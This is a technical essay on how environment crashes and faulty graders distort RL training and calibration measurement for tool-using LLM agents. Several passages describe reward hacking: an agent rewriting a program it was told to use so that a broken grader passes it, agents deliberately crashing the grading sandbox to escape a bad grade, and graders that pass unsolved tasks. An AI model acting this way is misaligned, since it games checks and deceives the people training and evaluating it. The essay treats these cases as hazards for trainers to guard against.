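Suppose the model attempts the quarterly sales task eight times. Four runs report the correct $4.82 million, and three mistakenly sum the gross column. In the eighth, the agent picks the net column and checks the row count against the number of stores, but then the database server crashes. The trainer can treat that run in three ways.

| Treatment of the crashed run | Each success | Each real failure | Crashed run | Sum of advantages |
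|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its zero | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Score the group, then mask the run | +1 | −1 | – | +1 |
| Remove it before scoring | +0.87 | −1.15 | – | 0 |

If the trainer keeps the zero, it discourages checking the row count as strongly as it discourages adding up the wrong column. If it masks the run after scoring, the crashed run no longer trains the model directly, but its zero still lowers the mean from 0.57, the average of the seven valid runs, to 0.50. The trainer then reinforces the successes slightly too much and discourages the failures slightly too little. Removing the run before scoring avoids both problems.

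Masking after scoring makes sense for some runs. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* for runs that exceed the length limit, because training on them can make learning unstable. Exceeding the limit is usually the model's failure, so the run's reward should count toward the mean.

False zeros matter most on tasks the model has nearly mastered. If all eight runs would have passed but one crashed, the crashed run gets −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. Without the crash, the group would have had no effect, so the whole update comes from the false zero, and it discourages a run that was going well. Groups in which every run would pass become more common as training goes on. When Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained a coding model in the OpenHands harness, the share of groups with eight identical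 results rose from 44.7% to 51.4%, mainly because the model solved more tasks every time.

On a hard task, only one of eight runs may succeed. If a crash causes that run to be scored zero, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from it.

Some reward rules inevitably score some environment faults as agent failures. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a system for training software agents, sets the reward to the grader's score if the agent successfully submits a code change and to 0 otherwise. With this rule alone, a trainer can't distinguish a server crash from an agent that never finished.

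### Random noise and noise that follows behaviour

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a fair number of wrong rewards if they fall at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, writes ρ⁺ for the rate at which a grader passes wrong answers and ρ⁻ for the rate at which it fails correct ones. An approach that truly succeeds with probability p then earns an average reward of

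ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) p.

Subtracting the group mean removes the first term. The difference between a good approach and a bad one therefore shrinks to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ times its true size, but the good approach still scores higher. If a grader flips 7% of results in each direction, the difference is 86% of its true size, and the trainer can compensate with more runs.

This result depends on the errors being unrelated to what the model did. Long runs have more chances to hit a fault, as Pu and colleagues point out, and careful agents tend to have longer runs. Suppose 1% of tool calls crash and ruin the run. A careful approach makes 30 calls and would succeed 80% of the time if nothing crashed, while a quick approach makes 10 calls and would succeed 70% of the time. If crashed runs score zero, the careful approach averages a reward of 0.80 × 0.99³⁰ = 0.59 and the quick one averages 0.70 × 0.99¹⁰ =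 0.63. Training on these rewards would teach the model to stop checking its work, and adding more runs would make it learn this more reliably. Removing the crashed runs would return the comparison to 80% against 70%, provided that crashes were no more likely in runs that were going badly.

Experiments on graders support the distinction between random and systematic errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trains coding models while flipping test results at random, with new errors each time a task comes up, and notes that this does not represent a grader with persistent blind spots. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger or avoid. Some of these errors delayed learning, some left the model stuck at a lower level of performance, and some made training collapse. The grader's initial error rate did not fully explain the outcome,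 so a low error rate measured before training is limited evidence that training will go well.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Avalon-M1* from a large training run. They trained a model to work as a team of up to nine agents in 147 environments, audited the records every one to three days, and merged 305 fixes. They distinguish a lost session, which the trainer can retry or drop, from a fault that the environment returns as a real grade of zero. They warn that these zeros bias learning because they are correlated with the model's behaviour.

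Their list of faults suggests how the correlation arises. In 24 environments, agents working at the same time interfered with each other's files, counters or graders. A team that divided up its work would run into such faults more often than a single agent, even though the training was meant to encourage dividing up work. In 11 environments the model that graded the work failed, in some cases because the submission was too long. In another 34, the grader was wrong or the task was broken. These are counts of environments, so they don't show what share of the rewards was false.

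### What training teams found in their own runs

A team can mistake environment faults for a problem with its learning algorithm. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), training of an earlier version of the KwaiKAT Team's coding agent often crashed or improved slowly, and the team spent considerable effort adjusting the algorithm. It then audited a sample of early runs and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated workspace where the agent runs its commands.

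In the worst cases, one sandbox fault emptied the results of about 40 later steps. The agent kept issuing commands, and the final reward reflected choices it had made without any information. Incorrect system settings also made graders return wrong results on 6% to 7% of samples, and nearly full disks slowed the sandboxes so much that another 6% to 7% of runs timed out.

After the repairs, each of these two problems affected less than 1% of runs. The overall rate of sandbox errors fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer. The team was also changing other parts of its training, so this is good but uncontrolled evidence that the repairs helped.

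Pu and colleagues had a similar experience with AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. Before they stabilized their server, training runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks solved. Comparable runs reached 73% to 74% afterwards. No single change they tested in their training method had an effect larger than 17.4 points, compared with this gain of 26 or 27 points. They can't say how much of the gain came from removing false zeros and how much from losing fewer runs.

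A sudden fall in reward doesn't show which component is at fault. Du and colleagues saw the average reward on their validation tasks drop from 0.556 to 0.150 because a problem with the task setup let only 60 of the 172 runs reach the grader. If the other 112 runs counted as zeros, the model passed about 43% of the graded runs. In another case, all 1,024 runs ended after a single turn because the software for reading the model's tool calls was incompatible with the model.

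In a third case, the model itself caused the drop in average training reward, from 0.351 to 0.050. Setup failures never exceeded 1.6% of runs around that time. In the records, the model had stopped calling tools and was writing its shell commands as ordinary text. The reward curves alone would not have distinguished this case from the other two.

### A grader that rejects the correct answer

Some false zeros come from a defective grader and recur every time the task is run. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TMax, a collection of synthetic command-line tasks for training. The agent had to configure Nginx, a web server, to pass uploaded files to a program supplied with the task. That program accepted a file only as a named field in a web form. The agent followed the instructions and passed three of the four tests. The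 last test sent the file's contents without a form, so the supplied program correctly returned an error, and the run scored 0.

If all eight runs in a group follow the instructions, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing, which wastes computing time but does no other harm. But if one run rewrote the supplied program to accept any upload, it would pass and get an advantage of +2.65, while the seven runs that followed the instructions would get −0.38 each. The model would learn to alter software it had been told to use.

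In another TMax task, the grader favoured the worse of two solutions. The agent had to write a Rust program that kept only the letters a to z and spaces in a text. It used is_ascii_alphabetic, which accepts exactly those letters, and its output was correct. But the grader also searched the source code for "is_alphabetic", a function that accepts accented letters too, and failed the run because that name was missing. Attempts at this task would probably split between the two functions, and the trainer would then reward the less exact one.

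Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for such defects and found at least one problem in more than 60% of the TMax environments. The most common was a grader that could pass unsolved tasks, so false passes may have been a bigger problem than false zeros. They also removed tasks that a strong agent failed twice. This would catch many graders that reject correct work, but it would also remove some tasks that are just hard. A model trained on the remaining 3,500 environments did better than one trained on a random 3,500, but the first model was also penalized for repetitive commands, so the filtering may not explain the whole difference.

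Training systems that choose tasks by difficulty may select for unreliable graders. Du and colleagues first removed tasks that could not be built or graded reliably. They then kept tasks that a model solved one to three times in four attempts, because the model learns most from groups of attempts with mixed results. An occasional grader fault could pass the first check, and a task that the model always solves but whose grader fails at random a quarter of the time would then look ideal. Zarov and colleagues sample tasks more often when their runs have large advantages, which could have the same effect.

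### Training with tools that fail at random

Wu and colleagues tested how well training tolerates tool failures. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on TravelPlanner, in which an agent uses six search tools to plan a trip within a budget and other constraints. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They varied this chance from 0% to 10%, kept everything else the same, and tested the resulting models with tools that always worked.

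Test performance stayed roughly stable up to a 5% failure rate. At 10%, training was slower and less steady, and the final model did worse on every measure, including the share of trips that met all the constraints. Wu and colleagues attribute this to frequent failures, which keep the agent from completing successful runs and leave it with too few rewards to learn from.

These failure rates are per call, so the share of runs that met a fault was much higher than 5% or 10%. The example runs used to prepare the models averaged 9.2 tool calls. If the training runs were about as long, 38% would have met at least one failure at the 5% rate and 62% at the 10% rate. On that estimate, training held up with faults in more than a third of runs, while the KwaiKAT Team had serious trouble with faults in about 16%.

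The kind of fault probably explains much of this difference. Wu and colleagues' faults were easy to notice, usually went away on a second call, and didn't affect the grader. The sandbox faults included blank results with no warning and wrong grades, which an agent can't fix by retrying. The two teams also used different models, tasks and algorithms, so the comparison is only suggestive. The test covered one small model in a simulated setting, and it did not compare keeping the affected runs with removing them.

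### Deciding who caused the crash

Several teams now remove environment faults before scoring, but they draw the line in different places.

| Training report | Left out of scoring | Scored as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Faults that the server attributes to itself | Infinite loops and memory that the agent used up itself |
| Du and colleagues | Time limits and failed setups | Runs that reached a turn or token limit |
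| *iCoder-27B* | Runs that the grader could not judge | Execution failures not on a fixed list of system errors |

Pu and colleagues' rule is the most careful about what caused a failure. Their agent runs its own code, so it can produce any failure that the infrastructure can. Suppose two runs share a machine, and one uses so much memory that the system kills the process serving both. The run that used the memory scores 0, and the trainer sets aside the other, which Pu and colleagues call quarantine. The trainer then computes the mean and standard deviation from the remaining runs. In groups of 32, which they used for AppWorld, losing one run makes little difference.

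The rule is still a heuristic. If the server reports a crash that the agent caused as a server fault, the trainer removes a real failure and the agent's results look too good. If the server reports its own fault as the agent's, the run becomes a false zero. Pu and colleagues did not log how many runs they set aside, so nobody can check how much the rule affected their results.

A second experiment, on software repair, used a different reward. A run that ended in a crash or timeout, or without a usable code change, scored −0.2, while a wrong code change scored 0. In the group of eight sales runs, this rule would give the crashed run an advantage of −1.28 and each real failure −0.90. Unless the trainer first removes crashes that the server caused, such a rule penalizes the model more for those crashes than for its own wrong answers.

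*iCoder-27B* (2026), on a model for industrial coding, uses a closed list of system failures that trigger a retry. Every other execution failure counts against the model. The trainer leaves out runs that the grader cannot judge, and a group with fewer than two valid runs has no effect on training. The list limits how many failures the team can excuse, but an unfamiliar system fault will count against the model until somebody adds it. Before this change, every system fault scored zero, which penalized a whole family of tasks and made a broken service look like a lasting weakness in the model.

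Du and colleagues excluded 2.4% of runs in the OpenHands harness, 6.4% in OpenCode and 7.1% in Claude Code, all on the same sandbox system. Most of the Claude Code exclusions were for exceeding the time limit, which can be the agent's fault, so their rule probably excludes some of the model's own failures.

A fault in the harness can also cause a false zero, even when the sandbox works. *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents inside existing harnesses, discards runs with explicit sandbox failures such as connection errors. It also describes a less visible fault, in which the software that reads tool calls as the model writes them sometimes cuts short a correctly written call. Checking only for sandbox errors would miss this.

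### Excusing too many failures

If a trainer removes every run with a fault, the model can't learn how to deal with faults. Suppose the database goes down briefly during all eight sales runs. Three agents wait, query again and report $4.82 million, while five give up and present the $3.00 million for January and February as the full quarter. If the trainer keeps all eight runs, each run that tried again gets +1.29 and each run that gave up gets −0.77, so the model correctly learns to retry. If the trainer removes all eight, the model learns nothing. If it removes only the five failures, the three remaining runs all passed, so the model again learns nothing.

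A better rule is to remove a run only if no reasonable action by the agent would have saved it. If other runs in the group got past the same fault, a failure after that fault is at least partly the agent's. This comparison is fair only if the fault was equally severe in each run, since an agent whose database stayed down for an hour had less chance of recovering than one whose database came back after a minute.

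Excusing crashes can also encourage agents to cause them. Because agents may deliberately exploit graders, Zarov and colleagues rejected a design that would abort the session if the grading sandbox failed. Under that design, an agent could escape a bad grade by making the sandbox fail.

Rewards or filters that target tool errors can also discourage agents from recovering from them. Shang and colleagues found that 10% to 15% of tool calls contained errors even in runs with correct answers, because the reward depended only on the answer. They then sampled extra runs and kept the successful ones with the fewest tool errors and formatting problems. This filter suits their setting, where the errors came mainly from the model's own code, but with unreliable tools it would tend to discard successful runs in which the agent had recovered from a fault. Zarov and colleagues apply a small penalty to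 every step whose tool call raised an error. As they describe it, the penalty is the same regardless of the cause, so a correct query to a crashed database would incur it.

A team can teach recovery more safely by injecting faults the agent can work around. The KwaiKAT Team injects missing dependencies, temporary command failures, truncated outputs and noisy logs into some of its training tasks so that the model learns to keep investigating after an error. The team removes faults the agent cannot recover from, such as a grader that reads the wrong settings.

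A team can test whether its exclusion rule is too generous by retraining with every excluded run scored as a failure. Pu and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they say readers should want it. It would take a lot of compute, since their main AppWorld run alone used about 2,690 GPU-hours. A check that takes less compute is to log each exclusion with its task, tool and number of steps. If the excluded runs are much longer than the others, or come mostly from one kind of task, the rule is probably changing what the model learns.

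## Measuring an agent's uncertainty when its environment is unreliable

False zeros distort an agent's training, and they also distort measurements of its confidence. If an agent is 80% sure of an answer and the server then crashes, the log shows a confident prediction followed by a failure. Enough of these crashes will make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident.

### Two kinds of confidence

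When an agent reports 80% confidence on the quarterly sales task, the 80% could be the probability that its reasoning is right, meaning that net sales is the correct column and it correctly added up the rows it received. It could also be the probability that the user will receive the correct figure, $4.82 million, which also depends on the database, the network and the query tool.

Environment faults should lower the agent's confidence that the task will get done. They should not usually lower its confidence in its reasoning, because a crash doesn't make net sales the wrong column. If a fault strikes with probability f, then

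P(done) = (1 − f) × P(success without a fault) + f × P(success despite a fault).

Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time when everything works, faults occur in 10% of runs, and the agent never recovers from a fault. Its chance of finishing the task is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

An agent that knows the fault rate should therefore say 72% before it starts. If the database then goes down and stays down, its confidence in finishing should fall almost to zero, while its confidence in its choice of column should stay the same. A silent fault is harder to account for, because an agent that sees no sign of trouble has no reason to lower either number. An agent that has counted 40, 40 and 20 rows does have a reason, and if it reports the total anyway, it should lower both, since ignoring the count is a mistake in its own reasoning.

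### Calibration error

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts runs into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and success:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |success rateᵦ − average confidenceᵦ|

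Here nᵦ is the number of runs in group b and N is the total number of runs. The absolute value removes the sign of the gap, so a report should also state whether the agent was overconfident or underconfident.

Suppose an agent states 80% confidence in each of 100 runs, the environment breaks 10 of them, and the agent succeeds in 72. It succeeded in 80% of the 90 runs where the environment worked, which matches its stated confidence. Counting all 100 runs lowers its success rate to 72% and makes it look 8 points overconfident.

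The right figure depends on what the agent's 80% confidence referred to. If the agent was predicting that the task would get done, it was overconfident because it ignored a 10% fault rate, and excluding the broken runs would hide that error. If it was rating only its own reasoning, the broken runs should be excluded because they provide no evidence about its accuracy.

Dividing by 90 also assumes that the broken runs would have succeeded as often as the others. Without that assumption, the agent's success rate in a working environment could be anywhere from 72% to 82%. With only 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for 72 successes is about 63% to 80%, so chance could account for much of the 8-point gap.

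Calibration error also doesn't measure whether an agent notices a fault. Suppose one agent states 72% confidence in every run, and another states 80% when the environment works and 0% when it sees that the database is down. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the second warns the user. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), distinguishes them. The first agent scores 0.20 and the second scores 0.14, where lower is better.

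### When a judge removes the broken runs

A judge deciding which runs the environment broke can miss a broken run or excuse a failure that was the agent's own. In the example there are 28 failures, 10 caused by the environment and 18 by the agent. The table shows how different judges would change the result.

| Failures the judge removes | Successes | Success rate (%) | How the agent looks |
|---|---|---|---|
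| None | 72 of 100 | 72.0 | 8.0 points overconfident |
| All 10 broken runs | 72 of 90 | 80.0 | Calibrated |
| 6 broken runs and 2 real failures | 72 of 92 | 78.3 | 1.7 points overconfident |
| 6 broken runs and 4 real failures | 72 of 90 | 80.0 | Calibrated |
| All 10 broken runs and 9 real failures | 72 of 81 | 88.9 | 8.9 points underconfident |

The last judge finds every broken run but still distorts the success rate more than using no judge would. The judge that removes 6 broken runs and 4 real failures gets the right success rate only because its mistakes cancel, so a plausible rate is no evidence that a judge works. Such mistakes are probably common, because model judges have rarely recognized causes outside the agent.

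A team can correct for the mistakes if it knows how often the judge makes them. Let c be the share of broken runs that the judge catches and x the share of real failures that it wrongly excuses. If it removes R of F failures, the estimated number of broken runs is

B = (R − xF) / (c − x).

The judge that catches 6 of the 10 broken runs and excuses 2 of the 18 real failures has c = 0.60 and x = 0.11, and removes 8 of the 28 failures. The estimated number of broken runs is then (8 − 3.1) / 0.49 = 10, which is correct. The judge that catches all the broken runs but excuses 9 of the real failures gives (19 − 14) / 0.5, which is also 10. The team has to estimate c and x from failures with known causes. When c and x are close, the estimated number of broken runs becomes unstable, because the judge barely distinguishes the two kinds of failure.

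### Splitting the variance

Repeating a task shows how much the outcome varies, but not whether the variation comes from the environment or the model. A crossed design can separate the two sources. The team prepares several environment states, such as ten versions of the sales database and its tools with different faults, and runs the agent several times from each one. Each state has to behave the same way every time it is restored, which a matching snapshot does not guarantee.

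If Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and S is the environment state, the law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Var(Y | S)].

The first term is the variance of the success rate across states, which comes from the environment. The second is the average variance among runs that start from the same state, which comes from the model.

Suppose two of the ten states are outages, in which the agent always fails, and it succeeds 75% of the time in the other eight. Its overall success rate is 0.60, so the total variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The parts are

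- environment: 0.2 × (0 − 0.60)² + 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.60)² = 0.09
- model: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (0.75 × 0.25) = 0.15

The environment accounts for 37.5% of the variance but would cause half of the failures. In 100 runs, 20 would fail because of outages and 20 for other reasons.

The split also misses any fault that never changes. If the query tool cuts off every result at 100 rows in all ten states, the truncation adds nothing to the environment's part of the variance, even if it spoils every run. The crossed design measures the effect of differences between states, so a team that suspects a permanent fault has to include a state without it.

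Small samples make the environment's share of the variance look larger than it is. With four runs per state, the observed success rates would differ by chance even if all ten states were identical. This adds about 0.15 / 4 ≈ 0.04 to the apparent environment variance, and the team should subtract that amount.

### What current methods measure

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, surveyed 120 core papers and found almost no work on uncertainty in agents before 2024, a wave in 2025 and rapid growth in 2026. They treat tools and the environment as a separate source of uncertainty, which a model can't estimate by examining itself. The model can sometimes reduce this uncertainty by acting, for example by repeating a query or checking a second source.

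The standard way to divide a model's uncertainty does not provide the split between tool and model. It looks much like the variance formula:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models.

The formula compares models that are different plausible settings of the same network's parameters. Disagreement between them indicates missing knowledge, and the remaining uncertainty counts as noise in the task. But a deployed language model has only one setting, so the disagreement term is zero and the formula counts all uncertainty as noise, even when it comes from things the model doesn't know. The formula has no term for the state of the tools.

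Several methods from 2026 estimate the chance that the whole run succeeds, so one number reflects confidence in both the tools and the agent's reasoning. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent states a confidence from 0 to 100 with each action, and the target is the probability of eventual success given everything that has happened so far. The paper uses this target instead of the probability that the current step is correct because a long task often has several good next steps. Both a failing database and a doubtful choice of column should lower this number, so a user can't tell from a low value which one is the problem.

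*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates a coding agent's chance of success from the model's internal activations. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words throughout the run. The second paper's formal description allows for an environment that behaves randomly, but the signal still comes from the model. If a query silently loses 20 rows, the model may be just as sure of its next word, so such methods could easily miss the fault.

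Other work measures only the model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calking* (2026) evaluates ways to estimate a model's confidence in a tool call, so that the model can hold back before an irreversible action such as a payment. However, a correct call can still return a wrong reply. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), early methods had a model answer first and call a tool only if it was uncertain, and work from 2025 fine-tuned agents to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. Most of these methods decide whether to call a tool and cannot handle errors in its output.

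Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, come close to measuring confidence in reasoning alone. They tested fast models that choose an agent's next action from a list and give a probability for each option. The correct answers depend only on what the agent has already seen, so a hidden fault can't make a sound choice wrong. Calibration error ranged from 2.6% to 26.6% across the systems. They also asked factual questions about each situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. For the six most accurate systems, which include a slower reasoning model tested for comparison, 73% to 85% of wrong choices came in situations where the system had answered all of these questions correctly. The test separates two kinds of model error, misreading the situation and choosing badly, but it doesn't measure the reliability of the tools.

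According to Lin and colleagues, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that separates uncertainty about what the agent does from uncertainty about the replies it gets from tools and users. Lin and colleagues adopt the same distinction in their taxonomy, but in their own experiments they compute a single score for the whole run.

Those experiments covered four models and runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling early and late steps hid overconfidence late in the run, so the researchers recommend measuring calibration separately at fixed checkpoints.

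A team can't get the confidence for a run by multiplying the confidence for its steps, and an unreliable environment makes this problem worse because one fault can spoil many steps at once. Suppose an agent makes five database queries, and the only risk is a 20% chance that the database is down for the whole run. Each query then has an 80% chance of success, so a stated confidence of 80% for each is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.8⁵ = 33%, but the run succeeds 80% of the time. The product would be correct only if queries failed independently and any failed query ruined the run.

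Until a method can separate uncertainty about the tools from uncertainty about the reasoning, a team can ask the agent how confident it is in its reasoning and how confident it is that it will finish the task. The team can check the first estimate against runs where the tools worked and the second against all runs. If the agent's confidence in finishing is no lower when the tools are known to fail, it isn't taking those failures into account.

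### How consistent and predictable agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, provide the broadest measurements of these properties. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 GAIA tasks and on the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Each model attempted each task five times. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is

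(2p − 1)².

A task run five times gets a consistency score of 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if four runs succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so older consistency scores can't be compared with these.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports results for 15 agents, averaged over two benchmarks. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The agents also rated their own confidence after finishing, and the calibration error of those ratings ranged from 7 to 64 points. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The agents' AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75.

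The next table compares two generations of OpenAI's models, using the τ-bench results in Princeton's *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* and the GAIA results in its *Benchmark* listing.

| Agent and benchmark | Success rate (%) | Outcome consistency | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3 | 0.80 | 27 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5 | 0.83 | 11 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.76 |

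On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 solved far more tasks than GPT-5.2 and was better calibrated, but it was barely more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues find more widely that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models while consistency has improved little. On GAIA, the models' ability to tell successes from failures has not improved noticeably.

These scores can also be used to split the variance in an agent's results into variance between tasks and variance within them. Since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p), the average variance among attempts at the same task is (1 − consistency) / 4. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA this is 0.10, out of a total variance of 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23. So about 43% of the variance in its results came from differences between attempts at the same task, compared with about 26% on τ-bench. Estimating the within-task variance from five attempts per task understates it by about a fifth.

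The study can't separate how much of the 0.10 comes from the model and how much from the environment, because the researchers did not record environment states and run each agent several times from each one. On GAIA the agent browses the web, which can change between attempts, and on τ-bench it talks to a simulated user whose replies can vary.

One test injected faults into agents' tool calls and measured the change in average success. The fault score is the success rate with faults divided by the rate without them, capped at 1. Averages for the 15 agents ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, and eight scored 1.00. The type and number of faults explain much of the difference between these high scores and the experiments in which agents often accepted bad data. About 90% of the faults were easy to notice, such as timeouts and server errors. The injector chose 20% of calls to disrupt, but according to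 the published pseudocode, it retried each one up to three times before returning an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so an agent would receive a fault on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of its calls. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle unreliable tools.

None of the study's twelve metrics compares an agent's confidence with and without faults. The τ-bench prompt tells the agent to consider whether it met errors and how reliable its tools were, but asks for a single confidence in its solution. An agent that found the right answer through a tool it distrusts must combine its judgments of the answer and the tool into one number.

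Environment faults can lower AUROC as well as calibration. In the earlier example, 18 failures came from the agent and 10 from the environment. If the agent's confidence perfectly separated its successes from its own failures, but it got no sign of the environment's faults, its AUROC would be (18 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) / 28 = 0.82.

Defective tasks have a similar effect. Princeton reports that *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* had a success rate of 51.6% and a calibration error of 32 points on all 50 original airline tasks, 24 of which have known errors. In Princeton's results for the 26 sound tasks alone, the success rate was 67.7% and the calibration error was 19 points. Rabanser and colleagues expected this, since an agent that confidently solves a task will look overconfident if the reference answer is wrong. The defective tasks may also be harder, which could explain some of the difference.

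A fault in the team's own harness illustrates the limits of consistency scores. While checking the harness for ways to cheat on GAIA, the team found that the agent failed every task involving an .xlsx spreadsheet because of one missing import. The fault lowered the success rate, but it would have made the agent look perfectly consistent on those tasks, because an agent that fails all five attempts at a task scores 1 for consistency.

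### Where the split fails

An agent's choices partly determine which faults it meets, but the crossed design treats the environment state as something that happens to the agent. In the earlier example with ten states, two of them outages, the result changes if the agent uses a backup copy of the database in half of its runs and the backup keeps working during an outage. The agent's success rate in the outage states rises from 0 to 37.5%, and its overall rate rises from 60% to 67.5%. The environment's part of the variance falls from 0.09 to about 0.02, and the model's part rises from 0.15 to about 0.20. The environment's share therefore drops from 37.5% to about 10%, even though the outages are the same, because the agent sometimes avoids them.

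The environment's share therefore describes one agent in one set of states, and isn't a general measure of how unreliable the tools are. It also depends on how the team defines a fault. A fault set to occur on the fifth tool call will affect different queries in different runs, and one that begins after ten minutes will miss an agent that finishes sooner. Tying the fault to a particular tool is more consistent, though the agent can still choose another tool. A log of the faults each run encountered, with the success rate in each state, is more informative than the share alone.

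*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) shows how much an agent's path can drift between attempts at the same task. It analysed 22 models that each tried 108 tasks three times in Toolathlon, a benchmark with 604 tools. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Lee identified the tools that most successful runs on each task had used, and found that a call to a tool outside this set made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Successful and failed runs looked alike for the first half and diverged later.

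Lee attributes the mixed results entirely to randomness in the model's sampling, arguing that the task and its tools stayed the same. But temporary tool faults could also produce mixed results. If a tool times out in one of three attempts, the agent may switch to an unusual tool and then fail. Three attempts with no record of tool faults aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Rerunning the tasks from fixed environment states would show how many of the mixed results remain.

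Hosted models vary even at fixed settings, which also adds to the model's part of the variance. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, to remove randomness from sampling, but outcomes still varied between attempts. They point to causes on the provider's servers, such as rounding differences that depend on the order of calculations, and changes in how many requests a server processes together. The variance formula attributes these effects to the model, although they are faults of neither the agent's reasoning nor its tools.

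Even a small chance that a model changes its decision can add up over a long run. Li and colleagues sent the same decisions to one hosted model five days apart, and it made the same choice in 96.3% of 2,783 cases. If each decision independently had that chance of staying the same, only 47% of 20-decision runs would have no changes. The model may have been updated during the five days, so variation within an hour could be smaller.

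The server's variation can also be counted in the environment's part of the uncertainty, so the team should test the states in random order, just as a replay should alternate its changed and unchanged continuations. Random order does not remove the server's variation from the model's part. To do that, a team must run the model on its own machines, with settings that make its replies repeatable.
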